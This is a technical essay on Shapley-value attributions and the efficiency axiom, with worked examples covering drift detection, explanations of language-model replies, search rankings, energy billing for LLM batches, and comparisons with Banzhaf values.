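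When the model and baseline are fixed, the distribution of attributions can change only if the distribution of inputs does. A perfect detector on the inputs would therefore find every change that the attributions reveal. In practice, attributions can help by leaving out changes that don't affect the model and making the others easier to detect.

The third case is an example of a change they leave out. In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome by one standard deviation. A test of the inputs flagged the shift, but tests of the attributions and predictions did not. This avoids a false alarm if the feature really is irrelevant. But if x3 is the applicant's region, and people in a newly served region default more often at the same income and debt, then the lender has missed the only warning in its data. (With conditional removal, an unused feature can get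 a non-zero attribution, so this kind of change may leave a trace.)

The fourth case is concept shift. In a recession, people with the same income and debt as last year's applicants may default more often. The inputs, attributions and predictions stay the same, so no method based on them can detect the change. Mougan and colleagues state this limit and add that their method cannot predict how much accuracy a model has lost. The abstract of the 2022 workshop version of *Explanation Shift* made a more optimistic claim, that shifts in explanations can be a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing techniques.

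Attributions can help detect concept shift once labels arrive. The analyst trains a second model on the new outcomes and compares its attributions with those of the first. In one simulation, the outcome, apart from noise, changed from x1²·x2 to x1·x2². The distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions stayed the same, but the two models' attributions differed.

To track errors without labels, Mougan Navarro measures the spread of predictions from models retrained on random resamples of the data, and uses Shapley values to divide this spread among the features. The evaluation assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same near the training data.

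### Comparison with monitoring inputs or predictions

The first experiment, which already appears in *Explanation Shift* (2022), used two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. In the later versions, the model had learned to predict their product. With 50,000 samples from each period, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the distributions of one variable at a time, detected no change in either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on each feature's attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

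Monitoring attributions works clearly better here than testing one feature at a time, but no better than monitoring predictions. If the model has learned the product exactly, each feature's attribution is x1·x2/2, which is half the prediction, so a test of the predictions would have found the same change.

Later experiments included more competing methods. In one, the outcome was x1·x2 + x3, and the correlation between x1 and x2 rose gradually. In another, a model trained on US income data from white respondents received new data with a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table gives the correlation between each method's score and the size of the change. A value of 1 means that the score rose exactly in proportion to the change.

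| What the method compares | Rising correlation | New group, logistic regression as model | New group, boosted trees as model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
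| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Order of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attributions, classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Attributions are the most consistent method, scoring at least 0.98 in every column. They only narrowly beat the best competitor in the first column, and the simple input test does at least as well in the other two. The table doesn't show how small a change each method can detect or how often it raises a false alarm.

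The model's structure explains the first column. A higher correlation raises the average of x1·x2 but leaves the averages of x1 and x2 unchanged, so the average of a weighted sum of the raw features does not shift. The model multiplies x1 and x2, so their attributions do shift. The predictions shift too, but they also include the unrelated variation of x3, which has its own attribution.

Mougan and colleagues also trained an income model on Californians in 2014 and applied it to several states in 2018. The attributions changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the detector relied mainly on place of birth. When the model predicted employment instead, the detector relied mainly on citizenship. The detector is useful for finding out which part of a change affects a particular model. But they did not compare the size of the shift with the loss of accuracy in each state, so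 it isn't clear how worried the model's owner should be.

The AUC is also hard to interpret by itself. When half of the new data came from one unseen group, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and detector, so an alarm threshold that suits one combination may not suit another.

### The same test for groups of people

The detector becomes a test for discrimination if it has to tell apart two groups of people instead of two periods. Mougan Navarro trained a model on census data to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. A classifier trying to distinguish Asian from Black people had an average AUC of 0.502 using the model's predictions, about what chance would give, and 0.677 using the attributions. This is evidence from real data that attributions can differ considerably between groups when predictions hardly do.

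*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) claims that an AUC above chance proves that the model treats the groups differently, even if their outcome rates are identical. That depends on what "treats" means. In the second case of the earlier table, the model adds x1 and x2 for everyone. If the two periods were two groups, their attributions would differ only because their features do. Whether that is unfair depends on what the features are and why they differ. Similarly, a shift in attributions over time means that the model is receiving different inputs, not that the model has changed.

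### Does the sum have to be exact?

The guarantee about predictions holds for any attributions that add up to the prediction minus a fixed constant, including non-Shapley methods such as integrated gradients with one fixed baseline. It also holds for attributions that don't add up this way, if the analyst includes the prediction itself as an extra number in each list.

Attributions can also sum exactly to the prediction without being more informative than it. A rule that gives the whole total to the first feature satisfies efficiency, but it would miss the shifts of +1 and −1 because its attributions contain only the prediction. Shapley values reveal these shifts because they separate the effects of x1 and x2. Mougan and colleagues say that their approach works with any attribution method, such as Shapley values, that satisfies efficiency and gives unused features zero.

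They also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near each input and uses its coefficients as attributions. LIME detected both the rising correlation and a new group in the income data about as well as Shapley values did. LIME does not satisfy efficiency in general, because the linear fit is approximate and its constant term varies between inputs, although they write that it potentially can. The similar results suggest that the exact sum contributed little to detection in these two tests. LIME was much slower, and its random sampling can make the attributions unstable. The experiments didn't include integrated gradients or another non-Shapley method with an exact sum, so they can't show whether the Shapley weights themselves help.

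Mougan Navarro also compared marginal and conditional removal in four census tasks where the detector had to tell two ethnic groups apart. For income, the AUC was 0.736438 with one and 0.736439 with the other. Mougan Navarro takes this as a sign that the choice hardly matters when comparing whole distributions. But the model and the detector were both linear, and the detector's weights were almost identical under the two methods, apart from one sign that looks like a misprint. The two calculations probably produced nearly the same attributions, so this is a weak test of the removal rule.

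The method that compares feature importance rankings also starts from attributions, but it discards their sizes. If every feature's attributions rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the method finds no change, even though all the predictions have risen.

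## A language model's reply

Suppose someone describes a patient's symptoms to a chatbot and asks which disease is most likely. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) treats parts of the prompt as players and computes their Shapley values to find out which symptoms led to the reply. It removes a symptom by deleting it from the prompt.

The reply is text, so the analyst has to turn it into a number before dividing it among the input features. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different number the next time.

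### Two ways to turn a reply into a number

In the llmSHAP experiments, the model writes a new reply to each shortened prompt. A sentence encoder turns the replies into vectors, and the payoff is the cosine similarity between the new reply and the reply to the full prompt. Another possible payoff keeps the original reply and uses the log probability the model assigns to it after each shortened prompt. The table compares the two payoffs for an invented prompt with two sentences, A and B.

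| Payoff | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the full prompt's reply | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Log probability of that reply, in nats | −20 | −12 | −18 | −6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

As with representations, the similarity for the full prompt is always 1, so the total of 0.7 measures only how different the reply is when the model sees neither sentence. It doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is correct.

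In the second row, neither endpoint is fixed. The total of 14 nats means the two sentences make this exact reply about 1.2 million times as probable. The total can be negative for an unusual reply, but averaged over all the replies the full prompt could produce, it equals the divergence between the model's replies with and without the two sentences, which is never negative. This total doesn't depend on the correct diagnosis either.

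The payoffs also treat wording differently. If a shortened prompt makes the model write "probably flu" instead of "flu is likely", the similarity may hardly change, while the log probability of the original words may fall sharply. Similarity may also be very high between two replies that name different diseases in otherwise identical sentences.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several such payoffs on summaries and answers to questions. They divided the log probability by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), since longer replies otherwise have larger totals. If the reply in the example had ten tokens, its total would be 1.4 nats per token. The log probability ranked the parts of the input differently from the payoffs based on text similarity. Its rankings also did well on three measures of the effect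 of removing the top-ranked parts, so the researchers recommend it when the model's probabilities are available. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, they judged those from a similarity payoff to be more faithful, although an explanation that looks faithful may not be.

Even for a single token, the attributions depend on which number is being explained. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used integrated gradients to explain a token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability and its log probability. Over 120 questions, the average rank correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

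The log probability has the advantage of being a sum over the reply's tokens. By additivity, a sentence's attribution for the whole reply is the sum of its attributions for the individual tokens, so a user can ask which sentence led to a particular word. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values token by token, with retrieved documents as the players.

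Rescaling can also set the total after the attributions have been computed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for identifying which passages shaped a reply. The rule sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and counts a passage as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. At least one share must reach 1/k, so if any score is positive, at least one passage counts as a source, even if the model answered almost entirely from memory.

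### The model's own words as input

A language model generates one token at a time, using its earlier tokens as input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black".

When Nguyen assigned attributions to both the prompt and the model's earlier output, the earlier output got 29% of the total absolute attribution and the question got 25%. The question also influenced the earlier output, so its 25% share doesn't measure its full influence. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and assigned attributions only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions.

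In the log-probability game above, the original reply stays fixed and only the prompt's sentences are players. In the similarity game, the model writes a new reply each time, so removing a sentence from the prompt can change the first word of the reply and, as a result, the words after it. Nguyen treats rescoring the old reply and generating a new one as different questions.

Deleting part of a prompt can also leave unnatural text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the reply's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each token by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. This is conditional removal, with the language model supplying the distribution. A token's score is the log probability of the reply given the original prompt minus the log of that average.

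These scores need not add up to the total, because each is the effect of removing one token from the full prompt. In the two-sentence example, removing one sentence at a time gives 12 and 6 nats, which sum to 18 instead of 14.

The scores can still be useful. Shilpika and colleagues asked a small Llama model when the Cassini space probe was launched, and got a muddled reply. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, meaning that the reply would have been more probable on average with something else in its place. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence", which the model favoured, made the reply more coherent, though this is only one example.

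### Why random replies break the exact sum

The payoff of A alone is used twice in computing the attributions. It is added for A, when A joins first, and subtracted for B, when B joins A. If the program runs the model again each time, the two replies may differ. Suppose the reply used for A has a similarity of 0.8 and the one used for B has 0.7. A still gets 0.55, but B now gets 0.20, so the sum is 0.75 instead of 0.70. The extra 0.05 is half the difference between the two similarities.

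Naudot and colleagues restore the exact sum by storing one reply for each subset and reusing it. Every subset then has a single payoff, as in an ordinary game, so the intermediate payoffs cancel. Reusing replies also saves time, since with ten symptoms the program needs 1,024 replies instead of 10,240.

Without storage, the sum still holds on average. Fix the reference reply, and let m(S) be the average payoff over all the replies that the model could give to the subset S. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

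$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i]=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(S)\big[m(S\cup\{i\})-m(S)\big]=\phi_i(m).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary Shapley value for the game m, which has one payoff per subset. Adding up over all players therefore gives

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\phi_i]=m(\text{all})-m(\text{none}).$$

*Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) gives the same result for games with random payoffs in general. Fresh draws make the sum inexact in a single run, but the error isn't consistently positive or negative. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several replies per subset doesn't restore the exact sum, but with 100 replies per subset the typical error is a tenth as large.

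Storing replies doesn't make any one attribution more accurate. The formula for A uses each subset's payoff exactly once, so A's attribution varies just as much from run to run with stored replies as with fresh ones. Suppose the stored reply for A alone scores 0.7 instead of 0.8. A then gets 0.50 and B gets 0.20, which add up to exactly 0.70. The error has moved 0.05 from A to B, which the sum doesn't reveal but repeating the whole calculation with new replies would.

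Naudot and colleagues warn that storing replies may make the model seem less random than it is. (If the program also generates a new reply to the full prompt, that reply's similarity is no longer fixed at 1. It then measures how consistently the model repeats itself.)

### Which axioms survive

Naudot and colleagues also consider two shortcuts. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each part from the full prompt. The sliding-window method applies the Shapley formula to a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages each part's results over the windows that contain it. They list the axioms that each method satisfies:

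| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, fresh replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

They leave out additivity on the ground that they never combine games, although averaging attributions over repeated replies relies on it.

The "yes" for symmetry with fresh replies needs a condition, because symmetry holds only if repeated draws for the same subset give the same score. Suppose A and B each score 0.6 alone and 1 together, but the empty prompt scores 0.3 in the calculation for A and 0.5 in the calculation for B. A then gets 0.35 and B gets 0.25, although they have equal effects.

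The null player axiom holds for the observed payoffs, but that is a weak guarantee when replies are random. A sentence with no influence on the model will still seem to change some replies by chance, so its attribution will average zero over many runs but usually differ from zero in any single run, even with stored replies.

Naudot and colleagues use a game with four players, a, b, c and d, and windows of two players to show that the sliding window breaks efficiency and symmetry. The payoff is 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {b, c}, 2 for all four and 0 for every other subset. They calculate attributions of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, but their calculation leaves out the players outside the window, while their algorithm keeps them.

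When the outside players are included, c and d are always present in the window {a, b}, so the payoff is 0 until both a and b have joined and then 2. a and b each get 1. The same happens to b and c in the second window. In the third, a and b are always present, so the payoff starts at 1, falls to 0 when either c or d joins, and rises to 2 when both have joined. c and d each get 1/2. Averaging over the windows gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2 for a, b, c and d.

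These attributions sum to 3.25 instead of 2. Players a and c have equal effects on every subset in the original game, but a gets 1 and c gets 3/4. So the conclusion that both axioms fail is still correct.

### Testing the shortcuts on symptoms

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods with GPT-4.1 mini on a public data set of diseases and symptoms. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0.2. They used the Shapley values computed with fresh replies as the standard and measured how closely the other methods' attributions matched them.

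Stored replies gave the most stable agreement as the number of symptoms changed. Agreement fluctuated noticeably with leave-one-out, and a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. In a timing test with four to ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the shortcuts. For ten symptoms, a window of three needs at most 64 different prompts.

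The standard in this test is random, which accounts for part of any disagreement. The test measures agreement between methods, not whether a doctor could use the attributions to predict how the diagnosis would change. Naudot and colleagues present the medical prompts only as an illustration.

Nguyen checked more directly whether attributions with an inexact sum also rank tokens poorly. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Integrated gradients missed the total by a median of 47% even with 200 calculation steps, largely because the choice of subnetworks kept switching along the integration path. Yet removing the highest-ranked tokens first had more effect than removing tokens in random order for 91% of the explained tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens, the ranking beat a random order for 78%. The error in the sum was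 only weakly related to how well the ranking performed, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

### When the reply is already a score

The analyst can ask the model for a number instead of converting its text into one. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies Shapley values to several financial tasks of this kind. In one, a language model estimates the probability that a company belongs to each of six sectors. The company's description is "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", and the baseline leaves out "AI" and "lending".

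| Sector | Neither word | "AI" only | "lending" only | Both | "AI" gets | "lending" gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.545 | −0.225 |
| Finance | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.33 | −0.310 | 0.480 |

These totals are easy to interpret because the sector names specify which output to explain. Together, the two words raise the probability of "technology" by 0.32 and that of "finance" by 0.17.

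In a larger experiment, Chen and Guo gave ChatGPT-5.2 the risk section of a company's annual report and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. Each heading in the section was a player, and the baseline was an empty text. They computed the Shapley values 30 times and averaged them, using the linearity argument above.

For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the average score was 10.0. Credit risks got 4.04, market and liquidity risks got 2.75, and the other four headings shared the remaining 3.21. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Chen and Guo regard the large attributions for credit and liquidity as appropriate. But ChatGPT-5.2 came out long after the collapse, so it may have recognised the bank and known what happened.

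Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, the top of the scale. Unlike the similarity of a reply to itself, this score could have been lower. But because both banks scored the maximum, their totals can't show which is riskier. A heading can also get less at one bank simply because the other headings get more. When Chen and Guo sorted both reports under the same six headings, credit risks got 4.10 for Silicon Valley Bank and 3.18 for Wells Fargo, while regulatory and legal risks got 1.10 and 2.04. These figures show how each score of 10 is divided among the headings, but they don't show that Wells Fargo has less credit risk.

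A different baseline made the total more informative. For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the 2020 report as the baseline for the 2021 report. The total was 5.33, including +2.80 for financial and accounting risks and −0.70 for economic risks. Crocs had agreed to take on debt to buy another shoe brand, and the threat from the pandemic had eased.

The 95% confidence intervals were narrow, at 3.92 to 4.15 for Silicon Valley Bank's credit risks. They account for the randomness of ChatGPT's answers but not for any error it makes every time. Chen and Guo also found that removing the headings with the largest attributions changed the score more than removing those with the smallest.

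### Ranked lists

A search engine outputs an ordered list of documents rather than a number or a paragraph. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) turns the list into a number with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure of how well a list puts relevant documents near the top. The players are the words in the query and the documents.

NDCG adds up the documents' relevance scores, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides the result by the same weighted sum for the best possible order. The first place has a weight of 1 and the second 0.63. If two documents have relevance scores of 3 and 1, the right order gives 3.63 and the wrong order gives 2.89, so the wrong order has an NDCG of 0.80.

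If people have judged the relevance of each document, the total measures how much the words improve the ranking. It can be negative if the search engine ranks badly. Such judgments are often missing, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest inferring relevance from the search engine's own scores. If those scores come from the complete input, the search engine's order is the best possible order by definition. Its NDCG is then always 1, however good or bad the search engine is, just as the similarity of a reply to itself is always 1.

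Chowdhury and colleagues also state two conditions that a measure of ranking quality should satisfy. One is that raising a document's relevance must never lower the measure. NDCG breaks this condition. If two documents have relevance scores of 1 and 0 in that order, the NDCG is 1. Raising the second score to 2 lowers the NDCG to 0.86, because the more relevant document is now ranked second. This doesn't affect the Shapley axioms, which hold for any payoff function.

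To test the attributions, they scored each document by adding up its words' attributions, then compared the resulting order with the original one. For a ranker based on the language model BERT and the top ten documents, the rank correlation was 0.59, versus 0.45 for the best competing method. With 100 documents, it was 0.39 versus 0.28.

They also asked 30 people to put five passages in order using the attributions. The correlation with the search engine's order was 0.56 for RankSHAP, 0.52 for the best competitor and 0.23 for random attributions. This is evidence that attributions help people predict a ranking, but RankSHAP's advantage over the best competitor was small.

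### Questions about videos

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The players are video frames and the words of the question and answers, and the payoff is the logit of the correct answer's letter. The label therefore determines which logit is divided among the players. If a model chooses B when the correct answer is C, the attributions explain its logit for C.

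A logit can change without affecting which answer the model chooses. If removing a frame lowers the logits of all five answers equally, the answers' relative probabilities don't change, but the frame still gets an attribution.

Pollard and Wray then discarded the total. They added up the absolute attributions within each of three groups, the video, the question and the answers, and reported each group's share. On a set of 50 questions about long first-person videos, the shares for the model LLaVA-Video were 15% for the video, 15% for the question and 70% for the answers. For VideoLLaMA3, the video's share was 30%, but this was spread over as many as 180 frames. Sampling error may have inflated that share, because small errors add up when their signs are ignored.

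A separate test supports the finding that the models rely heavily on text. LLaVA-Video answered 72% of the questions correctly with the full input, 46% without the video, 76% without the question and 14% without the answers. It could apparently pick the right answer by matching the options to the video. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers, the video and the question had larger shares.

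They leave open whether the approach can work for open-ended questions, which have no lettered options. One could divide the log probability of the model's own answer among the input features. This requires no label, but it would explain why the model gave that answer, whether or not it was correct.

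## An energy bill and a feature ranking: when the exact sum is needed

A company that runs a language model usually serves many requests at once on the same graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs report only the total energy they use. If the company wants to bill its customers for that energy, it has to divide the total among them. It must add any energy it leaves off one bill to another, or pay for that energy itself.

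*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a batch's energy use among its requests. The requests are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the energy in joules that the GPUs use to serve only the requests in S. The total needs no label because it comes from a meter. The researchers can also measure the other payoffs by rerunning the batch without some of its requests. A lender can't measure a model's output for income and age in the same way, by leaving out debt.

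Luo and colleagues chose to hold the length of every reply fixed, because it can change with the other requests in the batch. They also chose to treat requests, not customers, as the players. If one of two customers has three of the four requests in a batch, that customer pays three quarters of any cost the requests share equally, but would pay half if customers were the players.

Providers usually charge by the token. The table compares three ways to divide the energy of a batch of eight requests. The token bill counts each output token as five input tokens, in line with commercial prices. The "alone" bill is proportional to the energy each request uses when it runs by itself.

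| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | By tokens (J) | By energy alone (J) | Shapley value (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, short reply | 4,157 | 124 | 356 | 113 | 127 |
| Shorter prompt, long reply | 987 | 413 | 228 | 316 | 357 |
| Short prompt, short reply | 173 | 110 | 54 | 83 | 50 |
| All eight requests | 9,247 | 1,700 | 1,324 | 1,324 | 1,324 |

All three bills add up to the total, so efficiency alone doesn't make a bill fair. Judged by the Shapley value, the token bill charges 301 joules, or 23% of the energy, to the wrong requests.

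### A formula in place of billions of runs

Measuring the exact Shapley value takes one run for every non-empty subset of requests. That is 255 runs for 8 requests but about 4.3 billion for 32.

Luo and colleagues avoid most of these runs by using a property of the hardware. The model writes each reply one token at a time, and at every step the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for all the requests in that step. For one model, a step used 2.66 joules with one request and only 9.15 joules with 256. The energy of a step is therefore a shared amount a, plus a smaller amount for each request. With this structure, the Shapley value of request i is

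$$\phi_i=e_i+\sum_{k:\,i\in M_k}\frac{a}{m_k},$$

where e_i is the request's own energy, M_k is the set of requests in step k, and m_k is their number. Suppose a is 2.6 joules, request A takes three steps and request B takes five. They split the shared energy of the first three steps, and B pays for the last two by itself. A's part of the shared energy is 3.9 joules and B's is 9.1, which add up to five times 2.6.

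The proof uses all four axioms, and each of them also protects someone who pays:

- Additivity lets the proof treat each step as a separate game. It also means that a customer pays the same whether the company bills by the step or by the batch.
- The null player axiom ensures that a request pays nothing for steps it wasn't in.
- Symmetry divides the shared energy of a step equally. It also stops the company from charging a shared cost to whichever request came first.
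- Efficiency ensures that the company recovers all the energy and no more.

Symmetry matters most when several prompts begin with the same text, which the GPU processes once and reuses. Assigning all the energy for that text to the first request gave errors of 2.0% to 13.2%, while dividing it equally gave errors of 0.2% to 1.1%. The error is the sum of the absolute differences from the measured Shapley values, as a share of the total. The token bill in the table has an error of 45.4%.

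Luo and colleagues tested the formula against Shapley values measured in 529,513 GPU runs. The measured values were exact for batches of 8 requests and estimated from random arrival orders for larger batches. When all requests started together, in batches of 8 to 256, the formula's error was 0.4% to 4.3%, compared with 13.4% to 61.3% for billing by tokens. In the largest batches, most of the formula's apparent error could be noise in the measured values.

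Real requests arrive at different times, and removing one changes which steps the others share, so the formula needs a correction. The researchers compute it by simulating the scheduler for many subsets of requests on an ordinary processor. The error was 0.5% to 6.4% with the correction. Without it, the error reached 17.9% for one set of 128 requests.

A drawback for customers is that a request's share depends on the other requests in its batch. When the same 32 requests ran in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, their shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could quote a price in advance and use the Shapley value to settle the bill afterwards.

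### When only the order matters

Many people who use feature attributions never need the sum. A lender may only want to know which three features mattered most in a decision. A common alternative for this purpose is the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a feature's contributions over all subsets of the others:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\Delta_i(S).$$

The Shapley and Banzhaf values belong to a wider family. Let Δ̄_k(i) be the average contribution of feature i to subsets of k other features. Each member of the family is a weighted average of these numbers:

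$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}w_k\,\bar\Delta_k(i),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, 1/n. The Banzhaf value gives more weight to middle sizes, because most subsets are near the middle in size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls these weighted averages semivalues. All semivalues satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency.

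Two games with three features show how far off the Banzhaf sum can be. The total is 1 in both.

| The payoff is 1 if | Shapley value of each | Sum | Banzhaf value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features are present | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| At least two are present | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

In the first game, a feature changes the payoff only if both others are already present, which is true of one of the four subsets of the other features. In the second, it changes the payoff if exactly one other is present, which is true of two of the four. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives a general formula for the sum. With three players, the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5 times the average rise in payoff from one player to two, plus 0.75 times the average rise from none to one and 0.75 times the average rise from two to three. In the sum of the Shapley values, each of these rises has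 a weight of 1.

A provider could not use Banzhaf values to bill for energy. In a step with eight requests, a request adds the shared energy only if none of the other seven is present, which is one of 128 equally weighted cases. Each request would therefore be billed for 1/128 of that energy, and all eight together for 1/16.

The provider could multiply every Banzhaf value by the same factor to reach the right total, but the result would violate additivity. Suppose requests A, B and C share a step with a shared energy of 12 joules, and C then runs alone for another step that also uses 12. Ignoring the requests' own energy, the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 16. The Banzhaf values are 3, 3 and 15, which add up to 21 instead of 24. Multiplying them by 24/21 gives 3.4, 3.4 and 17.1. C is then assigned 13.7 joules for the step it ran alone, although that step used only 12. Rescaling each step separately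 would give the Shapley values of 4, 4 and 16.

For feature attributions, rescaling also makes different predictions harder to compare. A Banzhaf value of 0.2 always means an average change of 0.2 in the output, but rescaling multiplies the values by a different factor for each prediction. If the Banzhaf values add up to a negative number and the total they are rescaled to match is positive, the factor is negative and reverses the ranking.

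### The case for giving up the exact sum

Kwon and Zou (2022) argue in *WeightedSHAP* that efficiency isn't essential for a ranking, because multiplying all attributions by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged. This is true, but besides setting the scale, efficiency fixes the weights on the different subset sizes, which can affect the order.

Suppose a payoff is 1 if features A, C and D are all present, plus 0.3 if B is present. The Shapley value ranks A above B, with 0.33 against 0.30, while the Banzhaf value ranks B above A, with 0.30 against 0.25. Either order can be right, depending on what the user needs. B is more useful if the user can know only one feature, because A adds nothing without C and D. But if the user removes one feature from the complete input, removing A lowers the payoff by 1 and removing B lowers it by only 0.3.

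WeightedSHAP chooses the weights to suit the use. Kwon and Zou add features from largest to smallest absolute attribution and, at each step, measure how far the average output given those features is from the full prediction. The total of these errors is lower when the top features recover the prediction faster. The method tries 13 sets of weights, including Shapley's, and keeps the set with the lowest total.

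On simulated data with 100 correlated features and a linear model, WeightedSHAP scored 0.77 and the Shapley value scored 1.65. Using only the effect of removing each feature from the complete input gave 1.49, but these effects were the hardest to estimate accurately.

WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on this measure, because Shapley's weights are among the 13 candidates. A better test compares the predictions with actual outcomes, which requires labels. On data about aircraft wings, the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest gave a mean squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley ranking never achieved an error that low. On fraud data, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, and the Shapley ranking never achieved one that high.

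The Banzhaf value can also be faster to compute than the Shapley value. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on models built from decision trees. For a very deep tree that predicted flight delays, computing the Banzhaf values took 14 minutes, while the standard Shapley program took more than five hours.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values gave similar rankings for boosted trees, which combine many shallow trees. Turning one ranking of the top ten features into the other took an average of 0.3 to 3.1 swaps, compared with 1.7 to 6.8 for single deep trees. Some of that disagreement may come from rounding errors in the Shapley programs, which dominated the results in an artificial tree about 50 levels deep. Rounding error is now a weaker argument for the Banzhaf value, because *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) includes a numerically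 stable way to compute both.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used that method to compare rankings on 12 data sets with a form of the insertion test. The Banzhaf value did better than ten other semivalues, including the Shapley value, on 8 of the 12, sometimes by less than 1%.

But semivalues had the best result on only two data sets. On eight, the best method gave up both additivity and efficiency. These methods choose one number per feature so that the sums fit the payoffs of all subsets as closely as possible. Minimising the squared errors would give the Banzhaf value, but most of the winning methods penalise large errors more heavily than squaring does. On the remaining two, the best method gave up additivity but kept the exact sum. Li and colleagues conclude that no method is always best.

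An exact sum also fixes the total, so a larger share for one player leaves less for the others. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) measures the value of training examples instead of features. Adding noisy examples reduced the total Shapley value of the original ones by more than 25%, because the noisy examples also received shares. The Banzhaf values changed less.

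A user who needs only an order of features doesn't need the attributions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the order that does best in insertion and deletion tests. The quality of that order depends on the quality of the test, and Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a test.

### The case for keeping it

The exact sum matters when people use the attributions as amounts. Karczmarz and colleagues quote an earlier argument that when a model sets insurance premiums, a customer charged 200 euros above average may reasonably expect the listed reasons to add up to 200 euros. A ranking can't provide such a sum, and it allows fewer checks. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) tests the sizes of attributions separately from their order, and three of the methods it compares can't be tested on size because they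 only rank features.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and call efficiency the critical axiom for explaining models, because it connects the attributions to the quantity the user asked about. They treat the other axioms as optional. An analyst could keep the exact sum while weighting the arrival orders unequally, as asymmetric Shapley values do, or while dividing each group's joint effect unequally among its members.

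One of their examples shows that attributions can have the same sum but divide it differently. A model adds two independent features, x1 and x2, and ignores a third, x3, which is correlated with x1. If the correlation is 0.9, the Shapley value assigns 30% of the output's variance to x1, 50% to x2 and 20% to x3, while a rule based on proportional shares assigns 50%, 50% and 0%.

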